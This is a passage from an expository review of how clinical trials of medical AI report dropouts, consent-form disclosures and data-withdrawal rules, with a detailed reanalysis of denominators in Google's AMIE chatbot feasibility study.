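Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 trials of AI for heart and circulation problems and found a median score of 57% on the 14 AI items (range 21% to 86%). They scored items by the same generous rule as Martindale, yet their result is almost 30 points lower than Martindale's 86%. This suggests that scores depend heavily on how strictly the reviewers read each report.

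Algorithm version is the only item in the table that Zhong's trials reported more often than Martindale's. This may be because many reports say when the researchers developed the algorithm but give no version number, and reviewers differ on whether a date is enough.

Zhong and colleagues also read 21 trial protocols, only two of which described how the researchers would handle poor or missing input data. A team without such a plan may not record how many patients had unusable data, and then could not report the number later.

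### Language models as reviewers

Checking a report by hand can take hours, so Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to automate it in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. In April 2024 they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of the 41 trials in Plana's review, asked about the same 11 items, and compared the answers with those of Plana's team. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the team on 86.5% of answers, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%.

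These figures somewhat overstate how well the models did. On three of the 11 items, Plana's team had answered "no" for at least 90% of the trials, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them at least that often. The six models did worst on eligibility criteria for input data, agreeing with Plana's team only 48.8% of the time on average. For one trial, GPT-4 gave the patients' age range when the right answer was the minimum image resolution.

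People also have trouble with this item. Martindale's reviewers disagreed several times over whether a passage set criteria for input data or described what happened to bad data later. Luo and colleagues scored the 41 trials themselves, and their agreement with Plana's team had a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They call this moderate, though 0.65 is "substantial" on the scale they cite. They also concluded that Plana's team had got some answers wrong, so a model that matched Plana's answers perfectly would have repeated those mistakes.

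All six models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The disagreement between the human teams is a more lasting problem because it limits how precisely anyone can score a trial against CONSORT-AI, with or without a model.

### Whether naming the guideline helps

In Martindale's review, the 10 trials whose authors said they had used CONSORT-AI had a median score of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that named no reporting guideline. The difference is about six of the 51 items on the list. Using the guideline may not explain all of it, because teams that look up the right checklist probably also write careful reports.

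Two other results from the same review support that suspicion. The nine trials that named only CONSORT 2010, which has no AI items, had a median of 92%. Trials in journals that required CONSORT 2010 had a median of 86% on the AI items, compared with 79% in journals that did not. The requirement doesn't cover those items, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference directly. Martindale and colleagues suggest that the journals requiring CONSORT 2010 had closer editorial scrutiny, which may also explain the Cochrane result on journals that endorse CONSORT.

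Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covering 64% of the applicable items and the other 65 covering 47%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference remained statistically significant for only two items, on access to the AI and on how people and the AI handled the input together.

The guideline probably has some effect, mostly on items that authors can fix while writing, such as stating where to get the code. Authors can't report how many inputs were unusable if nobody kept count during the trial. To prevent that, researchers need a checklist before they start, which SPIRIT-AI is meant to provide.

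The 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed appeared in 52 journals. In May 2023, 28 of these journals required CONSORT 2010, but only two (*The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*) required CONSORT-AI, and a third, *Ophthalmology Science*, recommended it. The CONSORT-AI group had already contacted the editors of more than 110 journals. The two trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI both scored 100%, but two trials are too few to show much. Martindale and colleagues propose that submission systems ask authors what kind of study they are submitting and then automatically supply the matching checklist.

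Uptake of CONSORT-AI was still low in the later reviews. In Ong's review, 8 of the 28 trials published after the guideline cited it, and in Ko's review, 9 of the 74 reports did.

### What the scores say about participants

These reviews provide little evidence on whether AI trials report what happened to their participants. Plana, Zhong, Ko and Ong all scored only AI items, which don't cover dropouts. Martindale and colleagues scored the core items, with a median of 92%. The weak items they name include access to the full protocol (31%), who carried out the allocation (51%), sample size, harms and trial registration. They don't name participant flow or losses, which is mildly reassuring, although the rule on "not applicable" items raises these scores too.

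The evidence on how trials in general report participant flow is old. Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, found a flow diagram in 56% of 469 reports from 2009. The share was 62% in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 29% in other journals. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs*, which covered 133 trials in six major journals, found that participant numbers were reported far better after randomisation than before it. Only about half of the trial reports included how many people refused to take part.

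The best attrition figures for AI trials come from Ong and colleagues, who looked for attrition separately from the checklist. Of the 31 trials they reviewed, 30 reported it, with a median loss of 1.3% and a maximum of 18.4%. The median is well below the 9% of missing outcomes typical of trials in leading medical journals. Most of the AI systems gave their output to doctors and other staff, so patients had no app to stop using.

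Yet Ong and colleagues rated only 7 of the 31 trials as having a low risk of bias. They had some concerns about 15 and rated 9 as high risk. In most trials the patients and staff knew who was getting the AI, which was a bigger problem than attrition because it can change the care that staff give and how they judge the outcome. A trial that reports this openly and loses almost no participants can still give a misleading result.

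Reporting the losses doesn't make the analysis valid either. In the invented lung scan trial, useless software looked 4 points better because the researchers dropped 50 patients from the AI arm only. They could show those 50 people and the reason for dropping them in the flow diagram, and describe the quality check in the methods. A reviewer would then mark the items on exclusions and poor input data as reported, but the 4-point benefit would still be false.

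The full report would let a reader test the result. The AI arm had 500 people, of whom 450 were analysed and 360 got a timely diagnosis. If none of the 50 missing people got one, the rate for all 500 would be 72%, and if all of them did, it would be 82%. The control arm's rate was 76%, so the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to +6 percentage points, and the reader would know that the trial had not shown a benefit. A reader given only the two percentages, 80% and 76%, could not make that calculation.

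## What the consent forms of 114 AI trials tell participants

Neither CONSORT nor CONSORT-AI covers what participants were told about the AI, so the consent forms are a better source. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) read the forms of 114 studies that used AI and recorded what each disclosed about the AI, the risks and how participants' data would be handled.

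### How the researchers chose and scored the forms

Su and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial registry, on 21 June 2025 because, they write, no other registry makes consent documents public. They defined AI broadly, including any algorithm that does work normally requiring human intelligence. Of the 92 studies that named a type of AI in the registry, only two named a large language model, so the sample has very few chatbots.

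The sample also includes observational studies, in which researchers follow people without assigning them a treatment. The AI in such a study might analyse recordings afterwards without affecting anyone's care. Su and colleagues rated each study from 1 to 3 on four kinds of risk: how independently the AI acts, how far it departs from standard care, how much patients interact with it, and how much clinical harm it could do. The median total was 5, one point above the minimum, and only three studies counted as high risk. A vague description of the AI matters less in most of these studies than it would in a trial of a chatbot that gives medical advice.

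The posted form may differ from the one patients signed, and staff may have explained the AI aloud. Trials that enrol people unless they object may have no signed form to post. Su and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the forms.

### What the forms left out

Su and colleagues found that 66 forms (58%) did not disclose the type or use of AI. The same information was missing from only 34 registry entries, so at least 32 research teams had described their AI in the registry but not in the form they gave participants.

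The 58% may overstate the problem. Su and colleagues describe the missing information as the AI's type or intended use in one place and as its "methodology" in another. Most patients need to know whether the software advises the doctor or makes the decision, but not whether it uses deep learning. Some of the 66 forms may have explained what the software does in ordinary words without naming the technology.

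Twenty-one forms (18.4%) did not mention risks, and in another 42 the researchers told participants that there were no additional risks. Privacy was the risk mentioned most often, in 26 forms. Only three forms covered operational or technical risks, the category closest to AI malfunction, though some of the 21 forms that covered clinical risks may have mentioned wrong diagnoses.

Only 16 forms (14%) were both short and readable. Short meant under 15,000 characters, which takes about 10 minutes to read. For readability, the researchers used the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables:

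SMOG = 1.0430 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

The reading limit was grade 13, roughly the first year of college, or about three long words per sentence. The phrase "artificial intelligence" contains two. Most forms were short enough but too hard to read. Thirteen forms had a picture or diagram, and only one of those explained what the AI did.

Su and colleagues also write that forms for riskier studies tended to be harder to read. But the correlation was not statistically significant, and there were only three high-risk studies, too few to show a pattern.

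### Leaving the AI, the follow-up or the data

All 114 forms gave participants the right to withdraw, but to withdraw can mean to stop using a chatbot, to stop answering questionnaires, or to have the researchers delete answers already given.

Cragg, Clifton-Hadley and colleagues (2025), in *Standardising management of consent withdrawal and other clinical trial participation changes*, drew up 17 principles for handling these cases in the UK. They argue that the usual "right to withdraw" suggests that people are either fully in a trial or fully out of it. Someone who only wants to stop the treatment may therefore leave altogether, and the researchers lose outcome data that the person would have been happy to give. Others may feel pressured to carry on with everything to avoid letting the trial down.

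Under these principles, researchers keep collecting data until a participant explicitly asks them to stop, and don't treat lost contact as withdrawal. This matters for apps, which people can abandon without telling anyone. In a survey of 280 people, 96% agreed with the main messages, though nearly all lived in the UK and most worked in research. Some respondents worried that researchers would pressure people to stay, so Cragg and colleagues added a principle that participants decide how their participation changes.

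A trial report should count these decisions separately because they affect the results differently. CONSORT's flow diagram has lines for people who stop the treatment and people lost to follow-up, but none for deletion, which removes data the researchers already had. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, the guidance for trials of social and psychological treatments, asks authors to separate people who stop treatment but still provide outcomes from people who leave the trial and people whom the researchers exclude. It has no separate category for deleted data either.

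Researchers can report deletions in the text. In one trial report quoted by Hopewell and colleagues, the listed exclusions from the main analysis included people who withdrew and refused to let researchers use data already collected. Readers also need the number of such people in each arm.

### What each rule does to the results

Su and colleagues found no information in 51 forms about what would happen to a participant's data after withdrawal. Under 30 forms, the researchers would destroy the data, and under 29 they would keep using what they had already collected. Only four forms gave participants a choice.

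Suppose a chatbot has no effect. Researchers allocate 100 people to the chatbot and 100 to usual care, everyone answers the final questionnaire, and 50 people in each arm have improved. Then 10 people in the chatbot arm who did not improve decide the chatbot was useless and withdraw.

| Rule in the consent form | Forms in the review | Improved in AI arm | Improved in control arm | Difference in points |
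|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers keep using the data | 29 (25.4%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Researchers destroy the data | 30 (26.3%) | 50 of 90 (55.6%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | +5.6 |
| Participant chooses, and 5 of the 10 want deletion | 4 (3.5%) | 50 of 95 (52.6%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | +2.6 |
| Nothing stated | 51 (44.7%) | Depends on a later decision | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 to +5.6 |

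If the form has no rule, the researchers may end up choosing one after they have seen the results.

Once the researchers destroy the data, the 10 people's outcomes are missing. A reader who knows this can calculate worst-case bounds of 0 to +10 points, which include the true effect of zero. But if the researchers also erase the record that these 10 were allocated to the chatbot, the flow diagram might begin with 90 people in the AI arm and show no losses.

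Researchers can avoid this by keeping a minimal record. In *Comparison of "IN-REC-SUR-E" and LISA in preterm neonates with respiratory distress syndrome*, the protocol for a trial of breathing treatments for premature babies, researchers destroy clinical data only after a formal erasure request. Even then, they keep the record number, the arm and the reason for withdrawal, which is enough to count the person in the diagram.

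If someone leaves in week two and refuses further contact, the researchers will never have a week-eight score, even if they keep the data already collected. But they can use the earlier scores to estimate it, or to check whether the people who left were already getting worse, as long as those scores haven't been deleted.

### What the rules require

Under the ICH guideline on good clinical practice, researchers should tell participants how follow-up works for people who stop treatment or leave the trial, and what happens to their data. The 51 forms with nothing on data after withdrawal did not meet this guideline wherever it applied. Its list of what to explain has no item specifically on AI, but it does include the product under test, which in an AI trial would be the AI.

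The rules on deletion differ between countries. In the US, the FDA requires researchers to keep all data collected before a person withdrew (*Data Retention When Subjects Withdraw from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, 2008). It is concerned that, as in the table, unhappy people who take their data with them make a treatment look better or safer than it is, and that dishonest researchers could encourage selected people to leave. The University of Utah's ethics board (IRB) therefore concludes in *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials* that the consent form in these trials may not offer to remove the data.

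Researchers can ask a person who is leaving the treatment to agree to further follow-up. If the person refuses, the FDA bars the researchers from consulting the person's medical records for the study, though they may still consult public records of deaths.

Outside FDA-regulated trials, US researchers have more freedom over data from people who withdraw. HHS (2010), the US health department, lets them keep and analyse the data, and the NIH, the government's medical research agency, notes that they may instead agree to a request to leave it out.

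The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explain how EU data protection law applies when a participant withdraws consent. If researchers relied on that consent to process the person's data, they must erase the data unless they have another legal basis for keeping it. Otherwise, they can refuse only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The Board thinks this is more likely in a study of a few people than in a large one.

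A large sample protects a study against a few scattered deletions, but not against deletions related to the outcome. If the trial in the table had 100,000 people per arm, and the same 10% of the AI arm withdrew their data, the false benefit would still be 5.6 points. The MRCT Center (2026), a US centre for clinical trial policy, has asked the EDPB for clearer examples of when erasure may compromise a trial.

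Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets participants in some real-world tests of AI leave without giving a reason and ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but this does not affect work already done. A trial run in both the US and the EU may therefore need different consent wording in each.

### Whether telling people about the AI changes who agrees

The most direct evidence comes from ordinary medical care. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients about software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. After a brief description, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. After a longer one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) still agreed, so about a third of those who had first agreed changed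 their minds.

The longer description added several things at once, so the drop may have been due more to companies holding the recordings than to AI. In the same survey, 61 patients did not want the software's maker to have their data. The respondents were paid volunteers who had already encountered such software, and most had a college degree, so other patients might respond differently. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports a smaller survey on the same kind of software, in which 26 of 54 people were likely to opt in and 13 were unlikely to.

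The two surveys make it plausible that a fuller consent form would lead more people to decline, and that those who decline would differ from those who agree. However, neither survey measured consent to a trial, where people may also have to accept being assigned a treatment at random.

Leaving the AI out of the form could be worse for the trial. Suppose 20 of 200 volunteers would never accept an AI. If the form describes the chatbot, they decline before randomisation, and the arms remain comparable. If it doesn't, about 10 of them will be allocated to the chatbot, discover it and perhaps quit, while the other 10 stay in the control arm, which would cause differential attrition. One client interviewed for *I Don't Trust AI*, a study of college-aged counselling clients, said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI.

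### The proposed minimum list

Su and colleagues propose a checklist of 15 requirements for consent forms in AI trials, although the printed list has 17 lines. Three concern the AI: its type, role and independence; any departure from standard care; and how patients will interact with it. Researchers would also give risks as much prominence as benefits, acknowledge what they don't know, and tell participants about significant changes to an AI that evolves during the trial. The form would have to meet the review's length and readability limits, with a stricter reading limit for high-risk trials, and include at least one picture or diagram that the researchers have tested for comprehension.

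On data, the list covers storage, access and future use, and recommends giving participants a choice about what happens to their data if they withdraw. Researchers can't offer deletion in FDA-regulated trials, so participants could only choose whether to allow further follow-up. For other trials, the advice would be more useful if it included keeping a record of which trial arm a withdrawn participant was in.

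Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, rated the list from 1 to 5 on necessity, clarity, feasibility and fit with ethical principles. The data items scored highest, at 4.9 on average, and the readability items lowest, at 3.7. Su and colleagues then made minor changes to the wording and described the result as expert consensus. This exercise was much smaller than the survey and vote behind CONSORT-AI. The panel included no patients, and Su and colleagues did not test whether participants would understand a form based on the list better than the existing forms.

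## A clinic study of Google's AMIE chatbot: patients lost before, during and after the conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) counts the people who dropped out before, during and after a chatbot conversation at a Boston clinic. Of the 140 people who agreed by phone to take part, 20 never finished the consent form. Most of the losses are easy to trace because each patient used the AI only once. The study is small and has no control arm, so it can't show whether the chatbot helps patients.

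### How the study worked

Google built the chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to question patients about their symptoms and suggest possible diagnoses. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran the study from April to November 2025 at the hospital's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients. All participants had booked an urgent care visit, which at this clinic means a visit for a new, non-emergency problem.

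Patients typed to AMIE on a laptop or desktop computer up to five days before their visit, while a doctor watched their shared screen on a video call. The doctor could stop the chat for any of four reasons: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. Afterwards, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

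The clinician who saw the patient at the visit received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's medical record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether it was on AMIE's list.

The researchers planned to recruit until 200 people had consented or 100 had finished a conversation, whichever came first. The "100 patients" in the paper's abstract is therefore the point at which they stopped, and it is less informative than the number of people needed to reach it.

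### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

| Stage | Lost since the last stage | Remaining | Share of the 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed by phone | | 140 | 100% |
| Completed the consent form | 20 | 120 | 86% |
| Started the chat | 6 | 114 | 81% |
| Finished the chat | 14 | 100 | 71% |
| Attended the visit and entered the analysis | 2 | 98 | 70% |

The largest gap comes before the table starts. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and the written account of the flow goes straight from there to the 140 eligible people who agreed by phone. A coordinator checked bookings every day, sent eligible patients an information sheet through the clinic's online portal, and then someone phoned them. The other 1,312 visits must include patients who weren't eligible and probably many who said no or never picked up, but the account doesn't separate them. (Some may also be repeat visits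 by the same person.)

Brodeur and colleagues write that the study enrolled about 10% of urgent care visits, which matches the 140 people who agreed by phone (9.6%). The 114 who started a chat make up 7.9%, and the 100 who finished make up 6.9%. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, the public summary by Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), starts from the 100 who finished and omits the two earlier counts. An April 2026 version of the trial's registry record, copied on the site Syfrah, also gives the enrolment as 100.

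The reasons for the 26 losses before the chat are unknown. Some of the 20 may have read the form and changed their minds, as about a third of patients did in the survey on note-taking software when they got a longer description. Others may have run out of time, since they had only a few days before their visit. Legally, the 20 never joined the study. They should not be counted as failures of the chatbot, but a clinic that wants to know how much staff time it takes to get one patient through a chat should include them.

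Payment also affects these figures. Recruitment was slower than the researchers expected, and midway through they raised the payment for taking part from $25 to $50. Some people may have joined only because of the higher payment, and a clinic offering AMIE as ordinary care would presumably not pay patients to use it.

### When the technology fails

Of the 114 people who started the chat, five couldn't finish because the system failed, and two were found to meet an exclusion criterion. Another seven are grouped under "protocol deviations or patient technical issues". Hopewell and colleagues' objection to giving "protocol deviation" as a reason without explanation applies here too, since a reader can't tell how many of the seven had technical problems and how many deviated from the protocol.

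Later in the paper, Brodeur and colleagues write that roughly 7% of enrolled patients couldn't complete the study because of device problems. That figure seems to count all seven patients as having had device problems and to divide by the 100 who finished, whereas seven out of 114 is 6.1%.

Even so, the AMIE study separated the system's failures from the patients' problems, which many AI studies don't do. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed how developers had tested such tools in clinical use. None of the studies it covered reported whether errors came from the AI's recommendations, malfunctions or user mistakes.

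System failures could happen in any clinic that uses AMIE, but the supervising doctors attributed many of the patients' difficulties to the study's safety arrangements. Patients had to log in with a special username and password, and had to allow the video call to use their microphone and share their screen. A clinic without a doctor watching live would avoid some of these difficulties. However, the study accepted only people with a laptop or desktop computer, and Brodeur and colleagues think their figure understates how often technology would stop patients from using AMIE.

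After 50 conversations, the researchers also replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a shortage of computing power on the study's servers had made replies slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. CONSORT-AI's item on the algorithm version covers this kind of change, and Brodeur and colleagues report it, but their main accuracy figures combine the two models. Separate figures would not help much in comparing them, because with about 50 patients per model, the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 12 points even if both models scored 90%.

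Opinion is divided on whether researchers should change an AI system during a study. The DECIDE-AI expert group, which wrote the guideline for early clinical tests of AI, considered the question but made no recommendation, according to the trade press summary *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*. Changing the system lets researchers fix problems early, but it makes the results harder to interpret. In this study, the researchers might well have lost more patients if they had kept the slow model.

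### Which denominator answers which question

Brodeur and colleagues report a completion rate of 87.7%, or 100 of the 114 people who started. Of the 140 who first agreed, 71% finished. The first rate helps predict whether a patient who starts a conversation with AMIE will finish it, and the second helps a clinic predict how many of the patients who agree by phone will finish.

The accuracy figures also depend on the denominator. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of 98 patients (90%), and this was the first entry for 55 of the 98 (56%). Eight of the 88 were close matches rather than exact ones.

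| Denominator | Final diagnosis on AMIE's list | First on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 98 patients in the analysis | 90% | 56% |
| 100 who finished the chat | 88% | 55% |
| 114 who started the chat | 77% | 48% |
| 140 who agreed by phone | 63% | 39% |

Every row after the first counts missing patients as failures. This makes sense for measuring how often starting a chat leads to a useful list, because a patient whose session crashed got no list. For that purpose, 77% is the better number.

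The 90% figure is the better starting point for judging AMIE's diagnoses, because a crash doesn't reflect its medical reasoning. But 16 of the 114 patients who started are missing from the analysis. Accuracy among all 114 would be 77% if AMIE had been wrong about all 16, and 91% if it had been right about all of them. It would fall below 80% only if AMIE had been right about three or fewer. That seems unlikely, since most of them left for technical reasons, though people who struggle with computers may also be older and have more complicated illnesses.

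The way final diagnoses were made casts more doubt on the 90% than the dropouts do. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. In many of these cases, the diagnosis was the judgement of the clinician who saw the patient and had been sent AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced the clinician, some of the agreement is circular. AMIE was somewhat less accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference.

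Ratings of the chat have the same limits as the accuracy figures. After the chat, 89 of the 98 patients filled in the survey, which is 78% of those who started. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after using AMIE (p < 0.001), but that analysis covers only people who completed all three patient surveys. It excludes anyone who gave up, for example because of trouble with screen sharing, and who might have come away thinking less of AI.

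### Complaints that surfaced in the chat

The study excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for those. The researchers applied these exclusions using the reason for the visit in each patient's record. Two patients really wanted to talk about something else, one about a concern related to pregnancy and the other about a mental health concern, which came up only in their conversations with AMIE.

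These two patients count as losses, but AMIE arguably did its job, which was to find out why they were coming in. In both cases the real reason emerged. A clinic can't screen out such patients in advance, because their booking information is wrong, so it would keep seeing them if it deployed AMIE under the same rules. Two out of 114 is 1.8%, though with numbers this small the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. A fair measure of AMIE's performance in practice would include how it handles these patients, for example whether it passes them on to a person.

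In a randomised trial, exclusions like these could create a false benefit, as in the lung scan example. The chat would reveal hidden complaints in the AI arm, but control patients with the same complaints would stay in because nobody would ask about them until the visit. Suppose the AI has no effect, and 80% of ordinary patients have a good outcome but only 40% of those with a hidden complaint do. Dropping the 1.8% of patients with hidden complaints from the AI arm alone would make it look better by 0.7 percentage points. Dropping 6% would make it look better by 2.4 points.

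Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced the next step, a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

### The two who missed the visit

Two of the 100 people who finished the chat did not attend their urgent care visit. One had booked a video appointment but was outside Massachusetts at the time, so the clinic had to cancel it under state law. The other's symptoms had gone away.

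The first loss is close to random, because a patient's location on the day has little to do with how ill they are or how well AMIE did. The second patient left because they got better, so that loss is related to the outcome. Counting missing patients as failures, as in the 77% above, therefore treats a recovery as a failure. The effect is tiny with one patient, but it could matter more in a larger study of urgent care, where many complaints go away by themselves.

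Another possibility is that AMIE itself persuades people that they don't need a doctor, which could be good or dangerous depending on whether they are right. Records showed that the two patients who missed their visit both saw their primary care provider later and came to no harm from missing it. Without a control arm, it is unclear whether two in 100 is more or fewer than usual. Brodeur and colleagues treat the figure as a good result, but add that the volunteers were self-selected and may have been unusually engaged in their own care.

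Excluding the two patients wasn't strictly necessary for every outcome. The researchers analysed only patients who had both finished the chat and attended the visit, so that they could compare AMIE with the clinician. AMIE's side of the conversation was complete for both patients, and doctors could have rated its quality without knowing what happened at the visit, but the rated sample was still 98.

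### Clinicians who didn't see the transcript

AMIE's transcript can help a visit only if the clinician reads it. The researchers sent the clinician a survey after each visit and got back 60 of 98 (61%). In 16 of those 60, the clinician reported having had no chance to look at AMIE's output before the appointment.

The other 44 surveys were mostly positive. The clinician found preparing with AMIE helpful in 33 of them (75%), trusted the information in 28 (64%), and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25 (57%). But those 33 are only 34% of the 98 visits. If the clinicians in all 38 visits with missing surveys had read the transcript and found it helpful, the figure would be 72%. Brodeur and colleagues' figure of 73% for clinicians who read the transcript covers only the returned surveys, and the share across all visits could be anywhere from 45% to 84%. Clinicians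 who had not read the transcript may have been less likely to return the survey, in which case the true figure is lower than 73%.

CONSORT's flow diagram has no obvious place for clinicians who never open the transcript, though they are non-starters in the same way as patients who never open a chatbot. In this study, the main problem seems to have been getting the transcripts to clinicians. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, which took time. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the transcript separately from their usual preparation, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. Connecting AMIE to the record system could fix both problems.

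These losses also complicate the comparison between AMIE and the clinicians. Doctors who didn't know which was which rated the two sets of diagnoses as similar in quality (p = 0.6), and rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective. But some of the clinicians had read AMIE's list, so they weren't a group working without AI, and exactly how many had read it can't be determined from the study. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the transcript gave the clinicians extra information.

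The missing surveys did not affect the comparison, because the researchers took the clinicians' diagnoses from the medical records instead of the surveys. Using medical records is an easy way to protect an outcome from survey nonresponse.

The researchers first scheduled patient interviews for after the urgent care visit, but so many patients dropped out that they moved the interviews to straight after the chat. Twenty patients eventually took part. The change reduced dropout, but patients interviewed before the visit couldn't describe how AMIE had affected it. The ten clinicians interviewed were those with the most patients in the study, so they probably had more practice with AMIE than the others.

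### What zero safety stops can show

None of the supervising doctors stopped a chat for safety reasons. How strongly this suggests that the chatbot was safe depends on the number of chats and on what counted as a stop.

If the true chance of a stop is *p* per chat, the probability of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this probability 5%:

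*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 100 chats is stopped, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the rate of stops. At that rate, doctors would have stopped about 43 chats if AMIE had talked to the patients at all 1,452 visits. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on small early studies, argues for a formula that allows confidence levels other than 95%. At 99%, the limit for 100 chats is about 4.5%.

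*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on harms, also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms. In this study they looked very thoroughly. A doctor watched every chat as it happened, and after the first ten patients the researchers paused recruitment to read every transcript. They made no changes to the protocol.

The study's definition of a stop didn't cover every intervention by a supervising doctor. On three occasions the doctor spoke to the patient about the chat without stopping it. In the first, the doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient didn't have. In the second, the doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the doctor corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as a future one. The third intervention concerned a harmless error, but a patient using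 AMIE alone would have missed the other two. If the three occurred in different chats, the rate is 3%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%. The result therefore supports the safety of AMIE when a doctor is supervising.

The 14 unfinished chats don't appear in the safety count either. The plan in the trial registry, as copied in MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, was to count interruptions by the supervisor "in response to safety concerns", so a chat that ended because of a crash or a hidden mental health complaint would not count. That is reasonable for a safety measure, but readers could easily take "zero safety stops" to mean that no chat ended early. Brodeur and colleagues add to the confusion by saying in one place that the result covers all the interactions and in another that it covers the 100 conversations.

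Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so nobody in the study needed to go to hospital, and AMIE's ability to recognise such a case in a real patient remains untested. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from pushing the chatbot to give bad advice.

### Who took part

Over half of the clinic's urgent care visits in this period were by people over 60. In the study, 51% of patients were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and 10% are listed as preferring not to give their age. Most of that 10% are the eight patients who skipped the survey, whom the researchers put in the same category.

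Brodeur and colleagues say that the sample otherwise largely matched the clinic's urgent care patients, which they take as a sign that the results generalise. The match is fairly good on sex and race (68% women against 74%, and 49% White against 52%) but worse on illnesses. Rare or complex conditions made up 20.5% of the clinic's urgent care visits but 8.2% of the study. Hormonal and metabolic problems made up 6.4% of visits and none of the study. Skin problems and back or neck pain were each about twice as common in the study as in the clinic.

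Losses before the chat could explain this. The study required patients to own a laptop, use the online portal and have a single complaint, all of which are less likely among older patients with several illnesses. If rare conditions are harder to diagnose, the 90% accuracy would probably fall in the clinic as a whole. Readers can't use the 16 patients who started and were then lost to correct for this, because most of the people who would change the figure never reached the phone call.

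### A CONSORT diagram without a trial

This study was not randomised, so Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM instead of CONSORT, but they used CONSORT's flow diagram. TRIPOD-LLM has an item on patient flow. It also has one on how researchers handled missing data and why they left any out, but that item doesn't apply to this type of study, and the completed checklist marks it "Not Required". The study could therefore meet its guideline without explaining how the missing patients affect the 90%.

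The CONSORT extension for pilot trials (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) was a closer match. Its checklist includes the number of people whom researchers approached or assessed for eligibility. *Guidelines for reporting non-randomised pilot and feasibility studies* (Lancaster and Thabane, 2019) recommends using the extension for studies without randomisation too and ignoring the items that don't apply. Following it would have meant reporting a number between 1,452 and 140, which matters a great deal because the study's registered plan named recruitment as the primary endpoint.

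Not everyone agrees that the extension fits. In *Assessment of plan–execution fidelity in a fully digital workflow*, a single-arm study of custom-made plates for broken jaws, the researchers decided that no checklist fully matched their design and also borrowed the CONSORT flow format. Although they had only six patients, they reported assessing nine people and excluding three.

A pilot trial of computer-based brain training for people with Huntington's disease, *Feasibility and effects of cognitive training on cognition and psychosocial function*, did follow the extension. The researchers invited 170 people, of whom 46 didn't reply and 77 declined. Of those who declined, 39 gave a reason. Twelve said they lacked the time or the study was too demanding, and two said they had no computer or no experience with one. A similar breakdown in the AMIE paper would have shown how many patients the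 laptop requirement kept out.

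## A health app trial that randomised 5,960 people and analysed 802

Google's AMIE study had no control arm. A later Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), did have one, but most of its participants never used the chatbot. It tested software that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The abstract describes 802 adults who had 866 conversations, but doesn't mention that the researchers randomised 5,960 people.

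### One model, three sets of instructions

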